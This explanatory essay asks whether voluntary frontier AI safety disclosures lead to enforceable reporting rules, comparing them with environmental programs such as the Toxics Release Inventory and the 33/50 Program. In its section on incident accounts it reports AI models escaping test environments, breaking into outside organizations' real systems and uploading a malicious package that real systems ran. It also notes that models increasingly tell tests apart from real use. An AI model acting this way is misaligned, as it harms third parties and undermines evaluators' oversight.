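# Do voluntary frontier AI safety disclosures lead to enforceable reporting rules?

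## What AI companies disclose, and what would make it enforceable

Frontier AI companies are the few firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 they have published increasing amounts of information about the dangers of their models, including which hazardous abilities they look for, what their tests found and, more recently, what their models did that nobody intended. Most of this began as voluntary disclosure, meaning that companies published the information or gave it to governments without a legal duty to do so. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have since made parts of it mandatory. Even so, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) described most risk management in the field as voluntary, with only a few jurisdictions starting to write some practices into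 law.

Governments and the public learn much of what they know about frontier AI systems from the companies that sell them. A company that publishes voluntarily decides the timing and wording, and it can stop. Does voluntary disclosure tend to lead to enforceable rules, or does it make them look unnecessary? Environmental policy has faced the same question for about four decades, so it offers a much longer record to judge by.

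### Frameworks, system cards and incident accounts

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous AI capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, and GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counts 11 companies that have since adopted something similar. The early versions defined levels of capability and, for each level, the safeguards the company would need to have in place if a model reached that level. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

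Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, after a complete rewrite of the policy in February. The company now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its safety goals, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models. The policy also contains rules for outside review of those reports.

Some companies now keep both a voluntary framework and a legal one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company's practices align with Californian and EU law. Its older Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026) and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

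A system card, which some laws call a transparency report, is the document a company publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, covers one model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. The card runs to more than 200 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. The review deals mainly with what has changed since the last card because new ones now appear so often.

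Incident accounts are the newest and least settled kind of document. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of outside organizations. The model's instructions described its environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one case the model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins, so the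 public might never have learned of them without Anthropic's account.

In September Anthropic corrected parts of its July account. It reported a fourth incident that the first search had missed, and said it had since widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It also withdrew its explanation that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the model. It now found that the models had reasoned with a bias toward believing they were in a simulation, and had acted recklessly. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a correction that made it look worse. But nobody could have compelled it to do so under the policy it was following, and a less forthcoming company could have left the July account uncorrected.

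That summer, by contrast, OpenAI did not confirm that a swarm of its AI agents had targeted a German wiki until after Reuters broke the story (Fortune, 2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet; OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff. On September 16, the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six new reports. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases take longer, and OpenAI itself decides which of these categories a case falls into.

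OpenAI's research lead for alignment was only partly right in telling Fried and Sabin that there was "no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards". The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives a provider five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

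### From the White House to the first statutes

The companies first made such promises jointly in July 2023, when seven of them accepted eight commitments at the White House. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced commitments from eight more in September. The text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), covers testing by inside and outside experts, information sharing, protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), rewards for people who report flaws, and the labeling of AI-generated audio and images. It also covers public reporting, research on societal risks, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The administration called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing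 binding obligations", and the companies intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

Ten months later, on May 21, 2024, the UK government published a more specific promise, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA's copy of the text (2024) lists 16 organizations, which promised to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

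The Seoul text leaves signatories considerable discretion, however. They may withhold information from the public if disclosing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the details with trusted actors such as their home governments. They are to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks. They may also change their approach over time, provided they publish the change and their reasons.

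The first statutes overlapped with these promises. The EU enacted its AI Act in June 2024, California's governor signed S.B. 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Illinois had approved S.B. 315 by the time the Washington think tank CSIS finished the comparison in *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers nine texts and runs to June 2026. CSIS found that all nine, including the Seoul commitments, contain the same four duties: to have a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them.

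### Five tests of an enforceable rule

If a voluntary promise and a statute can list the same duties, the difference has to lie elsewhere. Enforceable reporting means a legal duty to report with specified content, a named recipient, a way to check the report and a penalty for breach. Five questions bring this out:

1. **Who must report?** An enforceable rule picks out companies by a criterion they cannot decline, such as a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a law covers a model.
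2. **What must they report?** The content has to be specific enough for a reader to recognize an omission.
3. **To whom?** A named office has to receive the report, by a date.
4. **Who checks?** Somebody outside the company needs a right to see the evidence behind the report.
5. **What follows a breach?** A regulator or a court has to be able to impose a penalty.

The sixth White House commitment is a fair test of voluntary disclosure because, of all the commitments, it deals most directly with reporting. The companies promised to publish a report for every significant new public release of a model within scope.

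The text fails on who must report, because it binds only the companies that accepted it and covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as reference points but no measure of "more powerful", so a signatory whose new model only equals the best one on the market arguably does not have to report.

It does better on content. The report should include the safety evaluations, significant limits on performance, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Readers would notice if a report left out adversarial results entirely, but not if it gave only the three most flattering results out of thirty. Companies also need to disclose tests of dangerous capabilities only as far as is "responsible", which they judge for themselves. The reports go to the public,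 which has some value, but no office is assigned to receive them and there is no deadline.

Outside checking of AI companies has grown a great deal since 2023, but it happens by invitation, and nobody has a right to it. Anthropic's agreement with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, gives METR wide access to the transcripts and staff behind the 2026 incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides must consent to extend it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which METR and three other groups examine the company's models and safeguards from the inside. These inspections may turn out to be better than most governments could carry out today, but they depend on the company's continued agreement. An earlier promise of access went badly. Four developers agreed at the UK's Bletchley summit in November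 2023 to open their systems for testing before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly relayed in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The commitment provides no penalty for breach. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the policy analyst Peter Wildeford writes that companies can withdraw from such promises whenever they want and face "minimal immediate repercussions". He adds that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a widely kept promise can become a standard of care. But that helps only after someone has been harmed and sued. Short of a lawsuit, people can criticize the company publicly. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz objected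 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had broken promises many people had relied on in making important decisions. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow in practice. Both views are defensible, but a purely voluntary policy provides no body to which either side could bring a complaint.

### The environmental programs

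Five programs recur in the chapters that follow, and they differ a good deal in how they fare on these tests.

The US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public register, in 1986 after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industrial sites above a certain size must report each year how much of each listed chemical they released, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. The register itself does not limit releases.

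In 1990, the EPA launched the 33/50 Program, a voluntary effort to get companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995 (Coglianese and Nash 2016, *Motivating Without Mandates*). Companies that committed got public recognition, and the EPA could track overall progress using the figures that sites already had to report to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI).

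The 1605(b) registry, named after a section of the Energy Policy Act of 1992, let American companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, and the reductions they claimed, to the Department of Energy. Companies could report on the whole firm or on selected projects, and they vouched for their own figures.

CDP, a nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Carbon Disclosure Project, sends companies a yearly questionnaire about emissions and climate risk on behalf of investors. A company may refuse to answer, though refusing does some harm to its reputation.

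The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) in 2015. The TCFD produced a template for reports but did not run a register. Its 2017 recommendations described what a company should tell investors about climate risk under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets.

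All five share a basic difficulty with AI, which is that the company produces the information about its own hazard and the regulator knows less than the company does. They also have a long record of evaluation. Researchers have studied voluntary environmental programs for decades, and Coglianese and Nash put their number at perhaps 200 in the United States and more than 300 in the European Union. They say a program's effect depends on how many firms join and how much the average participant changes. Where studies find any effect, it is generally small, and programs work best when the government can verify what members claim and compulsory regulation is a credible threat. The White House commitments came with such a threat, since the administration announced in the same document that it would pursue legislation, but they had no means of verification.

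The comparison has limits. Thousands of industrial sites report to the TRI, which lets researchers compare those that joined a program with those that stayed out. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. With so few, almost any statistical comparison is out of reach, and one company's change of policy can move the whole average. (A regulator might find 12 companies easier to watch, of course.)

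AI also lacks an agreed unit of harm. Pounds of a chemical are a crude measure, because some chemicals are far more toxic than others, but a site that releases fewer pounds of the same chemical has improved. Anthropic's four incidents don't easily allow a similar comparison. They involved seven test runs out of a very large number, and within six weeks the company changed its mind about what kind of failure they were. The American state bills that CSIS compared define catastrophe by thresholds such as 50 to 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and a reporting system ought to help prevent events of that size. Reports therefore have to rely on warning signs, mostly test results. These can mislead even when the company is honest, because models distinguish a test from real use more often than they did before, as Bengio and colleagues note. Publishing a report can also create risk if it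 shows readers how to misuse a model.

Finally, AI disclosure has to keep up with faster change than any of these programs did. The 33/50 Program could measure the same 17 chemicals in 1995 against a 1988 baseline. Anthropic issued nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Wildeford notes that aviation had decades to turn voluntary practice into regulation, and doubts there will be as much time for AI.

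## Why companies disclose without being required to

The White House commitments carried no penalty, yet companies have kept publishing safety information. Economists would not find this very surprising, because anyone who knows that a company is withholding information can reasonably suspect bad news, so silence also hurts the company. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed this idea in 1981, and economists now call it the unraveling argument. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a version in which the firm with the most favorable information discloses first. Outsiders infer that the silent firms have something less favorable, which gives the second-best firm a reason to disclose, and so on.

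The conclusion is too strong, since real companies withhold a lot of information. It assumes that disclosure is free, that the company has the information and everyone knows it does, and that outsiders can trust what it publishes. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI companies.

### A worked example

Suppose five AI companies have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, where higher is safer. Each knows its own score and can publish it or stay silent, but cannot lie. Outsiders know the five scores but not which company has which, so they value a silent company at the average score of the silent companies. Each company wants the highest possible valuation.

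If publishing is free and everyone starts out silent, outsiders value all five companies at 60. The companies at 80 and 100 publish to get a higher valuation. The remaining three average 40, so the company at 60 publishes too. The average then drops to 30, and the company at 40 publishes. The company at 20 has nothing to gain by publishing, but outsiders can work out its score because it is the only one still silent.

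Now suppose a company loses 15 or 25 points by publishing. It will publish only if its score minus that loss is higher than the average score of the companies that stay silent.

| Cost | Round | Silent at the start | Their average | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 publish, keeping 65 and 85 |
| 15 | 2 | 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 publishes, keeping 45 |
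| 15 | 3 | 20, 40 | 30 | 40 would keep only 25, so both stay silent |
| 25 | 1 | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 100 publishes, keeping 75; 80 would keep only 55 |
| 25 | 2 | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | 80 publishes, keeping 55 |
| 25 | 3 | 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 would keep only 35, so all three stay silent |

If disclosure costs 25, outsiders value all three companies at 40, even though their safety differs considerably. The least safe company, at 20, looks twice as safe as it is. The company at 60 looks less safe than it is, but it doesn't disclose because the cost of 25 exceeds the 20 it would gain.

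Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model has the same structure. A manager publishes news only if it is better than some threshold, and the threshold rises with the cost of disclosure, as Richardson (2001) explains in *Discretionary Disclosure*. Verrecchia later found that more precise information lowers the threshold, because withholding it harms the firm more. AI safety tests are far from precise, so on this account a lab should find it easier to withhold its test results than a factory would to withhold a figure for pounds of a chemical.

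Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* points out that disclosure changes individual firms' valuations but not the average, so whatever firms spend on it is a loss to them as a group. In the example with a cost of 15, three companies spend a total of 45 points and the average valuation is still 60. They would have done better to agree in advance that none of them would publish. The public may still gain if the information helps others avoid harm.

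### What publishing costs an AI company

The most familiar drawback of disclosure is giving away trade secrets. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a reporting system in which details of model architecture, data and training techniques would go only to governments, while other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, harms and safeguards. The paper acknowledges that these two kinds of information overlap, since a new technique for making a model follow its developer's intentions may be both a safeguard and a commercial advantage.

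Even a bare warning about a dangerous capability can help a competitor. A lab can give one only once it has evidence of the capability, so a rival may take the warning as a sign of how far the lab has got. In the model in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), the rival may respond by bringing forward its next research investment. This hurts the most advanced labs most, so they withhold warnings more often, even though theirs might be the ones others most need. In the five-company example, by contrast, the least safe companies were the ones that stayed silent.

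That result is theoretical, and labs also have reasons to advertise what their models can do. Ding still finds that if a lab warns only to reduce the risk of an accident that would hurt everyone, its warnings lower that risk on balance, even though they sometimes speed up a rival. Adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can also make each warning less likely to prompt a rival to speed up.

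Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favored sharing general findings widely but giving detailed scenarios only to trusted technical bodies, since too much detail could help people misuse a model. This is a sensible reason to withhold information, but companies could also use it as an excuse. If a biology result is missing from a system card, readers can't tell whether the company left it out for public safety or out of self-interest.

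Legal liability can both discourage and encourage disclosure. An incident report can become evidence in a lawsuit. Some workshop participants wanted safe-harbor rules to shield companies that report problems early, because unprotected companies may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. But Smith lists litigation among the reasons managers disclose bad news promptly, since investors may sue over a delay. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on whether a company expects the facts to come out anyway.

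### Tests nobody ran, and claims nobody can check

Managers also withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting future earnings, so lost earnings cannot explain all nondisclosure. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why they do this. One answer, which Smith develops from Dye's work, is that outsiders may not know whether the manager has the information.

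Suppose the example instead has ten companies, two at each score, and one of each pair has never run the tests. Publishing is still free. When everyone is silent, outsiders value each company at the average of 60, so the tested companies at 80 and 100 publish. The remaining eight average 52.5, so the tested company at 60 publishes too. The last seven average about 51, so the tested companies at 40 and 20 prefer to stay silent. Outsiders value the company at 20 at more than twice its true score because they cannot tell it apart from companies that never ran the tests.

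A frontier lab could not credibly claim not to know how well its model writes code, but outsiders have much more trouble telling whether it has looked for a particular hazard. Anthropic's first search of its test records missed an incident, so a company can be unaware of something in its own files. A competitor that never searched would have had nothing to report, and outsiders could not have distinguished it from a company that had no incidents.

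The most important assumption may be that published claims are true. Smith notes that an auditor, or the threat of a lawsuit, can make this assumption reasonable. Without such a check, the company that scores 20 can announce a score of 100, and outsiders have no reason to believe any company's announcement. A lab with good results therefore has a motive to invite outside evaluators, which may be part of the appeal of the voluntary inspections that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to. The unraveling argument would then apply to inspection itself, and customers would grow suspicious of any lab that refused it.

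But customers would have to be suspicious of companies that don't disclose. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. The informed players disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Without repeated feedback, many of the others were not skeptical enough about what was withheld. The informed players' beliefs about how the others would act were accurate on average, so they had good reason to expect withholding to work. People choosing an AI model get very little feedback about severe risks, because such failures are rare and often happen out of sight. Many also could not interpret the test results if they had them.

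Readers also want different things. A system card showing that a model is good at finding software flaws might attract a security company but alarm a regulator. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, silence is the safest choice when a firm is unsure what its audience wants, and a lab with both kinds of readers is often in that position.

### When the threat of exposure makes companies say less

Lyon and Maxwell (2011) found in *Greenwash* that exposing companies that publish only their good news can backfire. They define greenwash as selective reporting of a company's environmental or social performance, so that everything it publishes is true but the overall picture is too favorable. Their examples include the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which promoted its advanced wastewater systems when it had installed them on 3 of its 26 ships. Those three sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest.

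In the model, a company has two activities. Each succeeds with probability *r*, which outsiders know, and the manager has probability *θ* of learning how each one turned out. The manager can publish or withhold a result but cannot lie. If the company publishes one success and says nothing about the other activity, an activist investigates. If the company is hiding a known failure, the activist catches it with probability *α* and imposes a penalty *P*. The activist punishes only the concealment, not the failure itself.

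What matters is how the expected penalty compares with the most a company could gain by hiding a failure:

*η = αP / (u − d)*

Here *u* is the value of a success to the company and *d* is the value of a failure. A manager who knows of one success and one failure always publishes only the success when *η* is zero. When *η* is 1 or more, publishing only the success never benefits the manager, who instead chooses between publishing both results and publishing neither.

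Companies with poor prospects then publish both results, because a success improves their image a great deal and a failure only confirms what people expected. Companies with good prospects keep quiet, because they gain little from another success and outsiders give them the benefit of the doubt. The dividing line is a success rate of *r* = 1/(2 − *θ*), where *θ* is the chance that the manager learns each outcome. If *θ* is 0.5, the line is about 0.67, so a company with an 80 percent chance of success on each activity says nothing. If *θ* is 0.9, the line rises to about 0.91 and the same company publishes both results. At penalties between zero and 1, companies with middling prospects still greenwash at least some of the time.

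Lyon and Maxwell offer suggestive evidence. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to environmental matters in their annual reports. This fits the prediction for firms with poor environmental prospects, though the amount of space is a crude measure of candor. Activists also gave BP a mock award for greenwash in 2002, while Exxon, openly skeptical about climate change, attracted less of their attention.

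AI has a similar asymmetry. Critics could accuse Anthropic of breaking its promises in February 2026 because it had published them, but they could not accuse a developer with no safety framework of the same thing. In the model, however, the activist follows a fixed rule and the company cannot improve its performance. Real critics also attack companies for the failures they admit to, which makes silence more attractive than it is in the model.

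A company finds it harder to stay silent when it has better internal information, but the company in this model has no incentive to acquire that information. A manager with a failure to hide would rather be able to plead ignorance. Lyon and Maxwell cite a study finding that many US firms avoided a standard environmental management system because they wanted to limit public access to internal information. They suggest that governments may have to push firms to adopt such systems. For AI, this is a reason to require specified tests even where a law leaves publication voluntary, because a company that stays silent will find it much harder to plead ignorance once everyone knows that a result exists.

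### What moved companies in practice

The best evidence on motives comes from studies of who joined the EPA's 33/50 Program. Joining was not quite the same as disclosing, but it was a public commitment that others could hold against a company. Sam, Innes and Khanna (2006) reviewed these studies in *How do Voluntary Pollution Reduction Programs (VPRs) Work?*

The evidence for public pressure as a motive is clear. The first Toxics Release Inventory report, in 1989, led to hundreds of articles naming the worst polluters, the "dirty dozens" of states and counties. The voluntary program let those companies win public credit for improving, and several studies found that firms with larger releases were more likely to join. The evidence for pressure from customers is less certain. Two research teams found that companies more exposed to consumers joined more often, but three later studies found no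 significant effect. Those three pointed instead to past boycotts, to firms that wanted a good public image and already published environmental reports, and to investors who preferred companies with fewer environmental liabilities.

Companies also wanted regulators' goodwill. Firms that had faced more inspections were more likely to join, although one study found this only in the chemical industry. Firms that might have to pay to clean up many hazardous waste sites were also more likely to join, as were chemical companies that expected costly new air-pollution rules. Zhang and Khanna (2020), in *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement*, cite evidence that regulators shifted inspections from participants to nonparticipants. In their model, joining relieves some of the pressure on a company but also exposes it to accusations of greenwashing, a risk that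 grows quickly with its emissions.

These motives apply only partly to AI. Journalists could name the dirty dozens because a law required every large site to report in the same units. AI labs choose most of what they publish, so it is hard to rank them the same way. Labs have also faced little routine inspection, so good behavior could not spare them much of it. Press exposure does seem to matter. OpenAI published its framework for reporting misalignment only after Reuters broke the story of the German wiki. This fits Lyon and Maxwell's prediction that some companies disclose more when they are more likely to get caught, but it is a single case.

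People who work at the labs tend to justify reporting in more public-spirited terms. Kolt and colleagues, who included researchers at Google DeepMind, wrote that it would make people more aware of the risks, encourage developers to adopt safer practices, and help governments decide what to regulate. These reasons may well be sincere, but they are easy to state, and a company's willingness to publish bad news is better evidence of its motives. Smith writes that managers in general publish bad news more often than the standard models predict, and suggests that some want a reputation for being forthcoming. Anthropic's unflattering correction of September 2026 is easier to explain by that motive than by any immediate gain.

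Kolt and colleagues would also give labs a more selfish reason to report. Under their proposal, only developers that contribute safety information would receive it from the others. In the five-company example, suppose a company loses 25 points by publishing but gains 10 points' worth of other companies' findings. The net loss is then 15, and the company at 60 publishes after all. But a company could contribute something trivial and still collect everyone else's findings, unless somebody checks what each one contributes.

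## Who joins voluntary programs, and what that does to the evidence

Companies under public pressure were more likely to join the 33/50 Program, and the same pressure gave them reasons to cut their releases whether they joined or not. Comparing members with nonmembers therefore risks crediting the program with cuts that would have happened anyway. This is a selection effect, a difference between participants and others that existed before the program but that observers can mistake for its result.

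### A worked example

Suppose a voluntary program asks factories to cut a pollutant, and some join. The table shows average emissions per factory for those that joined and those that didn't, with both groups starting at 100.

| | Five years before | Start of program | Five years after | Cut before the program | Cut during the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 | 60 | 30 | 40% | 50% |
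| Others | 100 | 80 | 56 | 20% | 30% |

If the agency in charge uses the earliest year as its baseline, it can truthfully announce that participants have cut their emissions by 70 percent. Counting from the start of the program, the cut is 50 percent. Factories that didn't join cut theirs by 30 percent over the same period, but participants' emissions were already falling 20 points faster before the program began. Both groups' cuts then grew by 10 points, perhaps because fuel became more expensive, so the best estimate of the program's effect is zero.

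Selection can also make a useful program look useless. If growing companies join more often, their emissions may rise simply because they produce more. Harrison, in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, describes a similar dispute over the energy conservation programs of the 1970s. Some analysts thought selection exaggerated the benefits, because joiners could save energy most cheaply. Another argued that selection hid some of the benefits, because joiners had the most to gain from the program and would have conserved less than other people without it. Harrison finds exaggeration more likely where a program pays no subsidy, since a firm that has already made its improvements can join and get credit for them.

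### How researchers correct for it

Ideally, researchers would assign companies to a program at random, but companies choose for themselves whether to join. Researchers therefore use difference in differences, matching, and models of the decision to join, often together.

Difference in differences compares the change among participants with the change among everyone else. Any fixed gap between the groups drops out, so it doesn't matter if participants polluted more all along. The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the program. In the example they would not have, so the simple version of the method gives a wrong answer of 20 points. Data from before the program show that the groups' trends already differed. Subtracting that earlier difference corrects the estimate, provided that the difference would have persisted.

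Matching pairs each participant with a similar nonparticipant. In the example, a researcher would look for nonparticipants whose emissions had also fallen by 40 percent beforehand, and check whether they then cut another 50 percent. Few companies match closely on size, industry, location and growth all at once, so researchers often use those characteristics to estimate each company's probability of joining, called the propensity score, and match on that instead. Matching cannot account for anything missing from the data, such as whether a chief executive cares about pollution.

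Modeling the decision to join is an attempt to deal with those hidden differences. It starts from an equation for the outcome:

*Y = β₀ + β₁D + β₂X + u*

Here *Y* is a company's emissions, *D* is 1 if the company joined and 0 if it did not, *X* is the characteristics a researcher can observe, *u* is everything else, and *β₁* is the program's effect. If environmentally minded executives both join programs and cut emissions, *D* is correlated with *u*, and the estimate of *β₁* includes the effect of their attitudes. To correct for this, the researcher writes a second equation for the probability of joining, uses it to infer from each company's decision what its *u* is likely to be, and adds the result to the first equation as an extra term. To do this reliably, the researcher needs at least one variable that affects whether a company joins but does not otherwise affect its emissions.

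Such variables are hard to find. In *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*, Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2007) tried the distance to the nearest EPA regional office and local membership in an environmental organization. Neither predicted well who joined, and the resulting estimates varied widely. The same program appeared to have cut plants' electricity costs by 76 percent or raised them by 82 percent, depending on the year the plants joined. The economists sensibly put more trust in matching.

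### Did the 33/50 Program work?

By 1995, releases and transfers of the program's 17 chemicals had fallen 55 percent below their 1988 level, beating the target of 50 percent. The EPA sent the first invitations in March 1991 but measured reductions from 1988 because that was the latest year for which it had data. As a result, more than a quarter of the reported reduction came before the program began.

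Harrison estimates how much of the 55 percent reduction the program could have caused. Cuts made after 1990 equal 40 percent of 1988 releases. Participants accounted for 27 of those 40 percentage points, and would have accounted for about 18 if they had only kept pace with nonparticipants. The difference is 9 points, or 11 percent of 1990 releases. Harrison puts the program's true effect below 11 percent, because the firms that joined may have been the ones already planning to cut. An article in Resources, *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, is consistent with this, describing the program as one result of a more proactive attitude that many companies had begun to adopt by the late 1980s.

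The best-known favorable study, Khanna and Damon's *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999), covered firms in the US chemical industry and jointly modeled their decisions to join and the outcome. It found that participation reduced toxic releases by about 28 percent during the first three years, according to Coglianese and Nash. Morgenstern and colleagues called it probably the gold standard in the field.

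Vidovic and Khanna's *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (2011) found no such effect, and neither did their 2007 study of firms. (This is Neha Khanna; Madhu Khanna wrote the 1999 paper.) The 2011 study covered 2,034 sites belonging to 197 companies that had joined, and compared the 126 sites that made their own commitments with the 1,908 that did not. The EPA recognized a whole company as a participant even if only one of its sites took part, so a site gained no extra publicity by making its own commitment. Between 1991 and 1995 the committed sites cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 46.3 percent, and the other sites cut theirs by 42.8 percent. After allowing for other differences between the sites, Vidovic and Khanna concluded that participation was not associated with the decline.

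That conclusion is a little stronger than their results support. One of their three main models, which took government inspections into account, showed a statistically significant drop among participants. In the first model, the central estimate is a cut of about 43 percent, but the margin of error runs from a cut of about 75 percent to an increase of nearly 30 percent. With only 126 participating sites, the study could have missed a fairly large effect. A second sample of 8,583 sites, 792 of them participants, also showed no significant effect, which makes the finding of no effect more convincing.

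The studies disagree partly because they treat time differently. Releases of these chemicals were falling at both participants and nonparticipants, so a model that doesn't account for the general decline may overstate the program's effect. Vidovic and Khanna gave each year its own term to capture the decline, and most of these terms were negative and significant. According to Innes and Sam (2008), the effect Khanna and Damon found disappears once the analysis allows for such changes over time. Innes and Sam still found an effect in their own study, mainly in 1991 and 1992.

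Other laws also make it hard to isolate the program's effect. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and companies had to phase them out under the Montreal Protocol. Harrison notes that these two account for 27 percent of the reductions between 1990 and 1995. When Gamper-Rabindran (2006) dropped them from the analysis, the program's apparent benefit in the chemical industry reversed, according to Morgenstern and colleagues. This matters for Khanna and Damon's study because its sample came entirely from that industry.

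The choice of comparison group also affects the results. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, found that participants reduced their releases significantly faster than nonparticipants, though the effect was weaker when they measured participation by firm instead of by site. An earlier version of their study included sites whose parent companies had never joined. Vidovic and Khanna applied the same method to their own data and found the opposite effect, a weakly significant increase in releases among participants.

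Researchers still disagree about whether the program reduced releases at all, but none of their work supports crediting it with the whole 55 percent. The effect they now dispute is much smaller.

### Climate programs and the chemical industry

Morgenstern and colleagues studied two climate programs that had no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory. Climate Wise, an EPA program that began in 1993, asked industrial firms to estimate their greenhouse gas emissions, pledge specific reductions and report on progress. The 1605(b) registry asked only for reports. Neither program had emissions figures for companies that did not join, so the researchers used confidential Census records of what manufacturing plants spent on fuel and electricity. They linked 377 of Climate Wise's 671 participants to these records, covering 2,311 plants, and 83 of the registry's 383 participants, covering 1,791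 plants.

They then matched each participating plant with a nonparticipant that was similarly likely to join, and compared how their energy spending changed. Neither program changed spending by more than 10 percent, and the effect was probably below 5 percent. Participation in Climate Wise was associated with a 3 to 5 percent increase in electricity costs, which disappeared after two years. Plants in the registry spent 4 to 8 percent less on electricity for at least three years. *Corporate Environmental Behavior*, their final report to the EPA, which funded the work, warns that other programs may have caused the savings, because most registry participants were also in at least one other program. Kim and Lyon found that the registry had no measurable effect on the carbon intensity of participating electric utilities.

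The economists did not find these results surprising. Energy costs money, so manufacturers already had a reason to use less of it, and the programs may have had little left to encourage, whereas toxic waste had no such price. This difference is a fair reason not to assume that a voluntary program will do as badly, or as well, in one field as in another.

After the Bhopal disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, its US trade association created a self-regulatory program, Responsible Care, in 1989 and made participation a condition of membership. The program's codes list more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed themselves, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

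King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's releases with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. Companies were more likely to belong to the program in 1990 if they were dirtier, larger or better known. The researchers judged how well known a company was by asking business students whether they recognized its name.

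Members then improved more slowly than nonmembers. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for every fixed difference between companies, but that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to the companies outside it. It seems at least as likely that nonmembers were responding to the new public data on toxic releases.

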